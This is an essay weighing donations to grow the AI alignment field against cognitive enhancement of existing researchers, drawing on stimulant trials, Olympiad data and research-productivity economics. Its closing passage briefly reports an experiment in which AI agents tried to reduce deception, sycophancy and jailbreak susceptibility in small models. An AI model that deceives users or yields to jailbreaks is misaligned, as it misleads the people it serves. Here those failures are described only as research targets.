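share = Φ(*rσ* − 1.28)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. With *σ* = 1 and a field of 600:

| Correlation of predictor with log output | Share produced by the 60 chosen | Gain from raising their output by 5% | Average output of each, in researcher-years |
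|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (choosing at random) | 10% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 | 14% | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.51 | 22% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.65 | 26% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 39% | 11.7 | 3.9 |

Only the product *rσ* matters. A donor gains no more from a very unequal field with mediocre prediction than from a fairly equal field with good prediction, so evidence of a heavy tail is of little use without evidence that output can be predicted. In the example, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th multiplies expected output by only 1.6 or 2.2, even with perfect foresight, which is less than the several-fold increase 80,000 Hours suggests is possible.

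### Exceptional and below-median recruits

Unequal output makes recruitment more valuable if a programme finds an exceptional person. In the example, someone at the 99th percentile of the present field produces 6.2 researcher-years annually, as much as ten median researchers. A drug that raised all 600 researchers' output by 1% would add about as much as recruiting that one person.

A median recruit adds only 0.61 researcher-years annually, and one at the 25th percentile adds 0.31. A donor who budgeted for average recruits would pay 1.65 times as much as expected per researcher-year if they were median, and 3.2 times as much if they were at the 25th percentile, before counting supervisors' time. Small programmes are particularly hard to judge. If recruits were a random sample of people as good as the present field, a group of five would have about a 5% chance of including anyone from the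 top 1%, while a group of 120 would have a 70% chance. Most small programmes would therefore look worse than they were, and a few would look much better.

The marginal recruit's quality depends on how well the programme selects. Suppose that applicants' future output is log-normal with a log standard deviation of 1, and that a fellowship accepts one applicant in eighteen, as MATS does. If its selection scores correlate at 0.5 with log output, the average fellow will produce 2.5 times as much as the average applicant, and the person at the cut-off 2.0 times as much. With perfect selection, the figures would be 5.0 and 3.0. So a programme with imperfect selection can expand with a fairly small loss of quality, which supports the MATS staff member's defence of the marginal fellow. But such a programme accepts weaker fellows to begin with and turns away some of the best applicants.

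None of this establishes how productive the average applicant would be. If the average applicant would produce a third as much as the average current researcher, the person at the cut-off in the first case would add two thirds of a researcher-year annually.

### Citations as a measure of alignment progress

Nearly all this evidence counts papers, citations or grants, and citations are a poor measure of progress in alignment. Many citations of a safety paper may come from people building more capable systems. A paper in a crowded subfield attracts more citations than an equally good one on a question that few people study. Alignment researchers also publish some work as blog posts and keep some inside companies, so citation databases may miss it.

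Citations may exaggerate how much researchers' contributions differ. One commenter on Daniel and Todd's post called citations a winner-takes-most market, in which researchers keep citing the best-known paper even if the next one is nearly as good. Another asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist with 1,000 times the citations, when the runner-up's work might be almost as useful. If citations do exaggerate the differences, the log standard deviation of real contributions is lower than that of citations, and a donor gains less by finding the best people.

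If alignment depends on a few ideas that almost nobody can produce, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen believe, citations greatly understate how unequal useful output is. Choice of topic adds to the inequality, since a brilliant researcher working on something irrelevant contributes nothing to alignment, however often others cite the work. But Daniel and Todd's own review left them slightly less confident that extremely unequal expected performance is widespread.

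### What each position has to assume about prediction

Donors need the least foresight when enhancement is cheap. If a drug costs $105 and is safe, a donor can offer it to all 600 researchers without knowing who is best. Foresight becomes valuable once treatment is expensive, and the donor can at least judge existing researchers by their work. Their colleagues can probably name many of the top 60, though no one appears to have tested this. The donor does have to assume that the best researchers would accept the treatment and gain about as much as the others. Harming them would also mean losing more research, since six months of work from someone at the 99th percentile is equivalent to about three researcher-years.

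Supporters of field expansion have to assume either that selectors can recognise promise in people with little track record, or that applicants are good enough that selectors don't need to. A programme that trains hundreds of people doesn't need to identify its future top researchers in advance, provided that it admits some of them and that its recruits' average output is high enough. Training only a handful of people is much riskier because the results depend more on the selectors' judgement.

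Supporters of strong enhancement must assume that whatever they raise, such as a score on an intelligence test, continues to predict research output far above the present human range. A comparison cited by Daniel and Todd gives some support for this within the range. People who had scored in the top 0.01% in mathematical or verbal ability before age 13 had achieved at least as much by age 40 as those in the top 1% had by 50. But this is a correlation among gifted people, and it doesn't extend to seven standard deviations. If Sinatra and colleagues are right about luck, even an extraordinary researcher would need several attempts at a great discovery, or several equally able colleagues making their own attempts.

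## Whether gains on cognitive tests become research output

No one appears to have given scientists an enhancer and then measured how much research they produced. Estimating the effect requires starting with gains on short laboratory tests, checking whether they carry over to harder problems, and then working out how much more research people with higher ability produce.

### Test scores after a single dose

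Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine) with a placebo. The participants were healthy, had slept normally and were mostly in their twenties. They took one dose, and most did the tests 90 to 150 minutes later. The table gives the average effect sizes, with an asterisk where the result was statistically significant:

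| Type of test | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Updating the contents of working memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | – |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
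| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |

Modafinil's overall effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 55th. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (Kredlow et al., 2019) found nearly the same effect in 19 trials, some of them in psychiatric patients. It estimated an effect size of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15), and 200 mg worked no better than 100 mg.

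Modafinil's significant result for updating is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because Roberts and colleagues tested the drug on eight types of task. With eight independent tests, there is a 34% chance of at least one significant result even if the drug does nothing. They also found no reliable difference in the drug's effect between types of task, and neither did Kredlow and colleagues. The evidence for methylphenidate's effect on recall is much stronger.

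Roberts and colleagues conclude that dextroamphetamine produces no improvement and can probably be ruled out as an enhancer, but their data don't quite support this. The overall estimate is the same as methylphenidate's, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47, so the drug could be useless or better than either of the others. The two very large figures for attention come from only two or three studies each, and neither is significant.

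Another 22 papers met the criteria but lacked usable figures. Many of them reported no effect, so the true averages are probably lower. If the missing papers averaged zero and each counted as much as one of the 47 included papers, modafinil's effect would fall to about 0.08 and methylphenidate's to about 0.14.

None of the tests closely resembles choosing a research question or finding the flaw in an argument. Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, cite a review in which most studies found that modafinil had no effect on problem-solving, and a few found that it impaired divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas.

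Simple tests may also hide real benefits. In PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), researchers who had reviewed the modafinil trials pointed out that healthy people already do very well on such tests, which leaves little room for improvement (a ceiling effect). The benefits looked much stronger when the researchers took this into account. Batistela and colleagues suspected the same problem in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, where participants scored at or near the maximum for attention. The drug improved their sense of wellbeing but not their cognition.

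Alignment researchers would presumably hit the same ceiling, but able people may also gain less from the drugs. Mihailov and Savulescu cite studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people with poor initial scores and impaired it in people with good ones. A ceiling can hide an improvement but can't cause a decline. The decline could still be due to chance, since people who score unusually well once tend to do worse the next time.

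### Creatine, brain stimulation and training

The other enhancers don't have clearly better results. In the creatine trial that Paul Christiano funded, Sandkühler and colleagues gave 123 adults creatine for six weeks and a placebo for another six. Scores on a working-memory test rose slightly, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning showed no clear change. Unlike the drug trials, this trial at least measured the effect of daily use.

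Brain stimulation usually means passing a weak electric current between electrodes on the scalp. Mihailov and Savulescu mention a meta-analysis that found a small but significant benefit from combining stimulation of the left front of the brain with working-memory training. But stimulation may also impair other abilities. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn new numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically, and stimulating another area did the opposite. A trial that tested only learning would have found the benefit of stimulating the first area but missed the impairment.

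Working-memory training makes people better at the tasks they practise and at closely related ones, but psychologists have found little improvement in reasoning, especially when the comparison group also does something demanding.

Gains can be narrow even when gifted people learn advanced material. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) randomly assigned 620 very able students from 44 countries to either an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, or independent study with equivalent materials. The course raised final exam scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Of the 39 students who later competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), those assigned to the course did better on the combinatorics problems but no better on the rest. With only 39 people, a modest gain on the other topics could have gone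 undetected, but the result suggests that the course taught students combinatorics without improving their general mathematical ability.

Training that improves only the trained skill can still be worth paying for if the job needs that skill. A course in the statistics of interpretability experiments can help someone who runs them without any far transfer, whereas exercises in remembering strings of digits would help that person only through far transfer.

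### Harder problems

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, avoided the ceiling by using a problem that people often fail to solve. They showed 40 healthy adults 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and asked them to pick the most valuable set that a knapsack could hold. The obvious method is to start with the items with the most value for their weight, but this gave the best answer in only one of the eight problems. People had to search systematically to solve the others.

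Everyone attempted all eight problems twice in each of four sessions, which were at least a week apart. They took modafinil, methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and a placebo, one per session in randomised order. They had four minutes per attempt and almost never ran out of time.

About half of the answers were correct. The drugs did not significantly change that share, but they did make people work harder. On methylphenidate, participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. On dextroamphetamine, they spent 19 seconds longer and made seven more moves. Modafinil's effects were smaller and not significant.

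The extra work did not improve the results. The average value of the knapsacks fell, apparently by about 0.3% of the best possible value, which hardly matters in itself, but the value gained per move fell significantly on all three drugs. The first full knapsack people put together also had less in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people's choices more random, which is a disadvantage on a problem best solved methodically.

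The drugs affected some people much more than others. Those who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlations were −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Bowman and colleagues say that this can't be regression to the mean, because they randomised the order of the sessions. Randomising doesn't rule it out, since a lucky placebo session can come first or last. But luck alone should push the correlation towards zero, not make it negative.

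The individual results are harder to trust because people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do badly on dextroamphetamine, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The study had only 40 participants, so the whole pattern needs replication before anyone relies on it.

If this effect is real, giving a stimulant to a whole field would be much less valuable. In the log-normal example used earlier, a 5% gain for all 600 researchers adds 30 researcher-years a year. If the drug lowered the output of the top 60 by 5% and raised everyone else's by 5%, it would add fewer than seven.

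The experiment also tested the link between simple tests and complex work. Participants took four standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and impulse control. People with better working-memory scores solved more knapsack problems, but the change in a person's test scores on a drug did not predict how much their knapsack performance changed. So a test can predict who does well at a task without predicting who will benefit from a drug. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate relationship between the two changes, but any estimate of research output based on gains in test scores has to assume that one exists.

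### Chess against the clock

A study of chess players found a more encouraging result, though it depends on which games are counted. Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, had 39 male players compete against a computer program set to each player's strength. On each of four days, they took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo and played twenty games with 15 minutes for all their moves.

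Over all 3,059 games, none of the substances improved results. Players on all three thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time. Modafinil and methylphenidate showed a significant benefit only after Franke and colleagues removed those losses, leaving 2,876 games, or adjusted for how long the games lasted. McClain (2017), in *Proven*, puts the benefit at 15% for modafinil, 13% for methylphenidate and about 9% for caffeine. ECNP's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) compares the benefit of the two prescription drugs to playing white in every game, and says that caffeine's was not significant.

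Removing the time losses can make a drug look beneficial when it isn't. Suppose a player scores 45 points in 100 games both on a drug and on the placebo, but loses six games on time with the drug and two without it. If we ignore the time losses, the score rises from 45 out of 98 to 45 out of 94, or by two percentage points, although the player did no better on the drug. This could explain a good part of the improvement of three to four percentage points that Mihailov and Savulescu report. A reader of McClain's article added that players probably ran out of time in difficult positions, many of which they would have lost anyway.

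Klaus Lieb, one of the researchers, told McClain that the 15-minute games were too quick and that later studies should use longer ones. Most research is slower still, so a drug that makes people think for longer might help a scientist more than it helps a chess player in a short game.

Franke and colleagues doubt that the drugs improve "the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit". They think players became more willing or able to spend time on a decision. Mihailov and Savulescu describe this as better control of the impulse to move quickly, which beginners have to learn and elite players already have. The participants were amateurs, whereas an experienced researcher may be more like an elite player and may already know when to stop and check a result.

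### More hours or better reasoning

In both experiments, stimulants made people spend more time on a problem, but the results conflict on whether the extra time was well spent. Researchers' hours are also limited, so someone who takes 10% longer over each problem and solves it 3% better will produce about 6% less in the same working week (1.03 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.94). To raise that person's output, the drug would also have to add working hours.

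A stimulant might increase research output by making dull work more bearable. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* cites research in which methylphenidate raised students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. Alignment research has plenty of monotonous tasks that researchers put off, such as cleaning data and rerunning failed experiments.

The combinatorics trial shows how much persistence can matter. About half of the students assigned to the course hardly took part, and only 15% stayed fully engaged for the 18 weeks, despite the promise of $500 prizes for the top third of participants. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that full engagement raised exam scores by 0.66 standard deviations, four times the average effect of being offered the course, assuming that the offer affected scores only through taking part. Everything measured beforehand explained only about 10% of the variation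 in persistence.

No one gave these students stimulants, so we can only guess that a drug would have kept more of them working. Professional researchers also have salaries, deadlines and colleagues to keep them working. But if the difference between starting and finishing a hard course is 0.66 standard deviations, and modafinil's effect on test scores is 0.10, an enhancer might help more by increasing motivation than by improving reasoning.

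Using a stimulant to stay awake longer might help a researcher the night before a deadline, but it probably won't provide two extra useful hours a day for years. Stimulants do have larger effects on people who are short of sleep, but trials on tired people mostly measure how well a drug restores normal performance. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* notes that repeated doses of modafinil did not stop performance from deteriorating over a long period without sleep. Mihailov and Savulescu cite a comparison in which naps preserved performance better than either modafinil or amphetamine.

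*Doping in chess*, a German review, finds that higher doses of caffeine have effects comparable to those of the prescription stimulants. Many researchers already drink coffee, but Bowman and colleagues asked their participants to avoid caffeine from midnight before each session. If the prescription drugs partly replace coffee, the gain over what researchers take now would be smaller than the gain over a placebo.

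### Ability and scientific output

Mathematics offers some of the best evidence on how much more research people would produce if an enhancer made them abler, because teenagers from all over the world sit the same International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) papers and their later publications are on record. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), the Olympiad study mentioned earlier, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point scored at the IMO was associated with 2.6% more publications.

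The standard deviation of the scores was 11 points. A contestant one standard deviation above another therefore had about 0.29 more log publications and, at 4.3% per point, about 0.47 more log citations. (The logarithms are of one plus the count, so that people with no papers can be included.)

Much of this difference arises because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22% of the contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point raised the chance of doing so by about one percentage point. This effect matters for recruitment, but a drug for existing researchers would not reproduce it, because they are already in the field.

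A rough calculation separates the two effects. Among contestants from rich countries, 26% earned a mathematics doctorate, and the average of log publications over the whole group was 0.53. If nearly all the papers came from those with doctorates, their average was about 2.0. In Agarwal and Gaule's regression that adjusts for national income, each point adds 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a doctorate and 0.027 to log publications. The higher chance of a doctorate then accounts for 0.011 × 2.0 = 0.022 of the 0.027. Dividing the remaining 0.005 by the 26% with doctorates gives 0.02 per point among them, or about 0.2 per standard deviation of the score. Small rounding errors could change this figure a lot, but it is probably closer than 0.29 to what an enhancer could achieve in working researchers.

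Ability seems to matter more for exceptional results. Each additional IMO point raised the chance of earning a doctorate by about 5% of the average chance. It raised the chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a rare honour, by about 10%, and the chance of winning a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, by about 14%. The Fields Medal figure is based on only around nine medallists. An IMO gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the top ten mathematics departments.

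The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children into middle age, also found that differences in ability predict achievement among people who are all very able. The earlier comparison of the top 0.01% with the top 1% suggested the same. There is no sign of a level above which more ability stops helping researchers. But the link may be weaker outside mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule mention a Finnish study that found only a fairly weak correlation between visuospatial IQ and becoming an inventor.

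These are all correlations across people who differ in many ways. A teenager with a high IMO score has usually practised for years, enjoys mathematics and knows others who do. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of the score reflects innate ability rather than practice. A drug that raised the score by a few points for one afternoon would not give someone that practice or enthusiasm.

Circumstances also make a large difference among people of the same ability. Contestants from low-income countries later produced about a third fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Making up for that would take 12 or 13 extra points, more than a standard deviation. The gap may partly reflect different interests or better-paid jobs elsewhere. But if weak universities and a lack of money explain even a quarter of it, helping one of these people to study or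 work somewhere better would be worth more than raising their ability by 0.10 standard deviations.

### From an effect size to a percentage

A rule of thumb can convert a trial's effect size into a gain in output. Suppose that ability *a* is measured in standard deviations among researchers, that its correlation with the logarithm of output is *r*, and that the standard deviation of log output is *s*. The best straight line through the data then has a slope of *r* × *s*:

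ln(output) = constant + *rsa* + everything else

If an enhancer raises *a* by *d* and leaves everything else unchanged, log output rises by *rsd*. Output itself is multiplied by e^(*rsd*), which for small values is close to 1 + *rsd*. So:

proportional gain in output ≈ *r* × *s* × *d*

With *r* = 0.3, *s* = 1 and modafinil's *d* of about 0.1, the gain is 0.3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3%. The correlation of 0.3 is towards the low end of the 0.22 to 0.65 range that Daniel and Todd found between intelligence tests and job performance. The earlier examples of unequal output also used *s* = 1.

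The IMO data provide a check, because they give *r* × *s* directly:

| Source of *r* × *s* | *r* × *s* | Gain if *d* = 0.10 | Gain if *d* = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, contestants with doctorates (rough) | 0.20 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Publications, all contestants | 0.29 | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Assumed values, 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Citations, all contestants | 0.47 | 4.7% | 9.9% |

The assumed values fit the publications well, but partly by luck, since other values of *r* or *s* would have been just as easy to defend. With *r* = 0.22 and the *s* of 0.65 estimated from computer scientists' grants, a *d* of 0.1 gives a gain of only 1.4%.

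The effect size and the correlation also have to be scaled to the same group, or the answer can be wrong by half. Trials measure *d* against the spread of scores among their own volunteers, and researchers probably differ less from one another than people in general do. If researchers' spread is two thirds as wide as the volunteers', a *d* of 0.10 in the trial is 0.15 among researchers. With a correlation of 0.3 measured among researchers, the gain is 4.5%. But a correlation measured in the general population already reflects the wider spread, so it should be combined with the original 0.10.

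### How far the estimate could be off

The rule's most doubtful assumption is that a test gain from a drug raises research output as much as a natural difference of the same size would. People who naturally score higher on a memory test tend to be better at many other things too, but a drug may improve only memory. The formula can account for this by multiplying the gain by *t*, the share that carries over to research. If *t* is 0.5, the 3% becomes 1.5%.

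Given the results of the knapsack experiment, *t* could also be negative. A donor who thinks there is a 60% chance that *t* is 0.5 and a 40% chance that it is −0.5 should expect 0.1 on average, which reduces the gain to 0.3%. That is less than the 0.8% needed to cover the cost of the drug and the medical appointments in the earlier example. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how even moderate doubt about the direction of the effect removes most of its expected value.

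Any tolerance would reduce the gain further. Roberts and colleagues could pool only studies of short-term use, and where participants took a drug for longer, they used the results from the first day. Their data therefore cannot show whether a drug still works after a year of use.

The volunteers may also differ from researchers. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil appears to help low performers more than high performers, and that it may impair creative and flexible thinking. If a drug has half the usual effect on able people, the 3% gain falls to 1.5%. If only half of that carries over to research, 0.75% is left, and subtracting a third for the missing papers reduces it to 0.5%.

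Other considerations would raise the estimate. Ceiling effects may have hidden part of the drugs' benefit. If progress in alignment depends on a few exceptional results, publication counts understate the value of ability. A *d* of 0.10 corresponds to 1.1 IMO points, which were associated with 3% more publications but about an 11% higher chance of speaking at the International Congress. Some of that 11% again reflects contestants who became mathematicians because of their ability, but perhaps half would remain after removing this effect.

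Working hours could matter more than either of these. If Will MacAskill's guess about the eight-hour day is right, each of the last five hours produces about a fifteenth of the day's value. A researcher who usually stops an hour early, but works the full day because of a stimulant, would gain nearly 7% of a day's output, more than twice what the rule gives for better reasoning. Cognitive tests that last a few minutes can't detect this gain, or the loss if the researcher then sleeps badly and works worse the next day.

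## Whether added researchers add up

Most of the arithmetic so far has added researchers together, so that 60 average recruits to a field of 600 supply 60 more researcher-years annually. Nate Soares doubts that alignment researchers "stack" like this. He argues that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people won't produce a solution in a quarter of the time, because people able to make progress usually have their own idea of what a solution looks like, so they start new directions instead of speeding up existing ones.

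In his deliberately crude example, every such direction would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Whoever starts first would then finish first, so adding researchers later would not make the first success come any sooner.

A commenter replied that most current research directions will probably fail, and that nobody can tell which until someone tries them. Adding researchers would therefore make it more likely that at least one is working on the right thing. Soares partly agrees. He describes the range of possible approaches as extremely broad and hopes that at least one newcomer has a promising idea.

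Soares and the commenter differ more on how many people can find their own research direction. Soares thinks such people are rare. The commenter keeps meeting people who have research intuitions but believe, probably correctly, that they must fit into someone else's agenda to get paid. If the commenter is right, a donor could get new research directions by paying already interested people to pursue their own ideas.

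Suppose that nine researchers each pursue a separate direction, and a donor can either add a tenth or make all nine work 10% faster:

| Assumption | Add a tenth researcher | Make the nine 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction succeeds after 30 years | No time saved | 2.7 years saved |
| Each direction has a 5% chance of success | Chance of any success rises from 37.0% to 40.1% | Chance rises from 37.0% to 39.8% |

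(The second row assumes that people who work 10% faster get through 10% more directions.)

If Soares's example is right, the tenth researcher is worthless and the speed is valuable. If the commenter is right, the researcher and the speed are worth nearly the same, so the donor should buy whichever is cheaper.

Soares's result still holds if the directions don't all take exactly 30 years. If each took between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, the quickest of nine would take 22 years on average. Adding a tenth researcher would save about two months, because they might find a shorter direction, while working 10% faster would save two years. But if even the shortest direction takes 20 years, neither option helps someone who expects very powerful AI within ten.

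### Diminishing returns to headcount

Economists often describe the loss from crowding with a single number, the power *λ* in

output = *c* × *N*^*λ*

where *N* is the number of researchers and *c* is a constant. With a power of 1, 10% more researchers give 10% more output. With a power of 0.5, they give 1.1^0.5 − 1, or about 4.9%, so 60 recruits to a field of 600 add 29 researcher-years instead of 60.

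The slope of the curve is *λ* × (output ÷ *N*), so the next researcher adds *λ* times the average output. If *λ* is 0.5, a recruit of average ability adds half a researcher-year, and a less able recruit adds less still. The median recruit in the log-normal example, who produces 0.61 researcher-years, would add about 0.3.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that research doesn't scale like car production, where a second factory doubles output, because a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing. Some steps also have to wait for others, and someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Trammell thinks a constant power overstates progress at very large scales, since it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. The difference matters for millions of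 automated researchers, but it hardly matters for 60 extra people.

Published estimates can mislead a donor because economists measure two kinds of return. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from a standard equation for technological progress:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The power *λ* again measures what extra effort achieves at a given moment, while *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If *A* and *I* both grow at steady rates, *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ* has to stay constant, so the growth rate of *A* divided by that of *I* equals *λ* ÷ *β*. In practice, this division gives only a rough estimate of *λ* ÷ *β*, and Erdil and colleagues warn that an accurate one can be quite complicated to obtain. Even an accurate ratio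 wouldn't be enough to work out *λ*, which a donor who wants more research in the next few years needs to know. A ratio of 1 is consistent with both *λ* = *β* = 0.5 and *λ* = *β* = 0.1, but 10% more effort speeds up progress by 4.9% in the first case and 1% in the second.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier estimates of *λ* and found an average of only about 0.2. The estimates were higher where economists had measured research effort in workers, and lower in samples of only rich countries. Most of the older estimates listed in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lie between 0.1 and 0.5, though one range reaches 0.85.

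| Power *λ* | Extra output from 10% more researchers | Researcher-years from 60 average recruits | Extra output from doubling the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 12 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 29 | 41% |
| 0.85 | 8.4% | 51 | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 60 | 100% |

The lowest value is hard to believe over a wide range of field sizes, because it would mean that 1,000 researchers achieve no more than one researcher working four times as fast. Low values are more plausible for small changes in the size of a field that is already large. Forecasters of AI progress have used 0.4 and 0.55 for research at AI companies.

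It's also unclear how far any of these numbers apply to alignment, since most come from patents or the productivity of whole countries. Erdil and colleagues warn that the data often can't rule out a power of zero. The measurements are poor, partly because it's hard to decide whose effort to count, so this doesn't show that research effort is useless.

Alignment has the same problem. By one count, three leading machine-learning conferences had 48 papers on AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025, while McAleese's headcount only doubled. This is probably because many of the authors were never among McAleese's 600. Few of the safety papers accepted in 2026 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Taken literally, the figures would imply a power of about 4, so that doubling the field would multiply its output by sixteen.

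An EA Forum member's rough guess is that doubling the technical alignment field might add as much output each year as the field now produces, or about half as much after allowing for diminishing returns. The lower figure corresponds to output growing as the field's size to the power of 0.58. Without better data, 0.5 seems a reasonable middle value for the exponent.

A large influx of skilled people can add even less if the number of jobs doesn't grow with it. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States, the output of the mathematicians already there fell, and some moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total. A programme that trains alignment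 researchers without funding jobs for them could easily repeat this, and donors can avoid part of the problem by paying for new posts too.

### Does a productivity gain escape the penalty?

If everyone in the field becomes 10% more productive, the field needs no new supervisors and has no extra people to coordinate. A faster researcher also finishes a sequence of dependent steps sooner, which adding another researcher often can't achieve. So a productivity gain should suffer less from diminishing returns than the same percentage increase in headcount.

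Enhancement doesn't avoid these problems entirely. Two groups that would both have found the same result in June may now both find it in May, and the second discovery is still worth little. The field will also run out of easy problems sooner, whether it speeds up through hiring or enhancement. A recruit may have an idea that none of the 600 would have had, whereas an enhanced researcher probably keeps the same blind spots.

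We can give productivity its own power, *δ*:

output = *c* × *q*^*δ* × *N*^*λ*

where *q* is the productivity of each researcher. If the whole penalty for headcount comes from duplicated work, *δ* equals *λ*. If it all comes from supervision and coordination, *δ* is 1. With *λ* at 0.5, a 10% productivity gain therefore raises output by somewhere between 4.9% and 10%. If half of the penalty comes from each source, *δ* is 0.75 and the gain is 7.4%. Matching that through recruitment would take about 92 average researchers instead of 60. This favours enhancement, but only by a factor of about one and a half, which is much smaller than the uncertainty over whether a drug improves research at all.

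Experiments reduce the advantage because a training run doesn't finish sooner when the researcher is more alert. If a project spends 40% of its time on training runs, working 10% faster in the remaining 60% speeds up the whole project by about 6%. The loss may be smaller, because researchers can do other work while they wait, and those who choose experiments better need fewer runs.

### Too few people to supervise

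Coordination seems particularly difficult in alignment at the moment. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people their organisations needed. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them, and even well-funded organisations can't take on many juniors. Each senior person can mentor only a few before the mentoring gets worse.

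Employers respond by hiring very selectively. They look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute almost immediately. Because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare, they rely mainly on references from colleagues they trust. Several wanted to observe candidates for longer, saying that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

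As MATS acknowledges, these are impressions from a small set of interviews. MATS also raises money to train junior researchers, which gives it an interest in how people see the shortage. But a shortage of mentors is an awkward finding for such an organisation to report, which makes the claim somewhat more credible.

The shortage lowers the value of a typical recruit. Suppose that a junior needs three hours of a mentor's 40-hour week, and that the mentor is an average member of the top tenth in the log-normal example, producing 3.9 researcher-years annually. Those hours cost about 0.29 researcher-years of the mentor's own work. A median recruit who produces 0.61 then adds a net 0.32, and one at the 25th percentile, who produces 0.31, adds almost nothing. (This leaves out the general penalty from *λ*, which already includes some supervision.)

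Enhancing a mentor is worth more if the time gained goes to supervising another recruit. Three extra useful hours a week would add 0.29 researcher-years of the mentor's own work, or let the mentor take on another median recruit, who produces 0.61. Taking on the recruit is worth about twice as much, provided that a suitable one is available and there is money for the salary. But freeing three hours in a 40-hour week requires a 7.5% gain. The earlier rule of thumb gives 3% for modafinil before any deductions, which frees only 1.2 hours, so two or three mentors would have to benefit to make room for one recruit.

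Donors can also free mentors' time in other ways. The interviewees reported growing demand for people who run projects and support other researchers. A good project manager could probably save a mentor three hours a week more reliably than a drug. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. MATS proposes standard written evaluations from mentors whose judgement employers already know. Extra mentor time would help less at the larger organisations that had capacity to grow but couldn't get approval for more staff.

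Recruitment can also relieve the shortage eventually, because some juniors become mentors. If one recruit in ten goes on to supervise five people at a time, a cohort of 100 creates 50 places. This is a good reason to value recruits for more than their first few years of output, but only if the donor thinks there is time for them to become senior.

### AI systems as research labour

Money for recruitment or enhancement could also pay for AI systems to do research. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that its automated agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A larger experiment followed in August.

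Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and sent it to a separate program that scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The agent then shared the result with the others and tried again.

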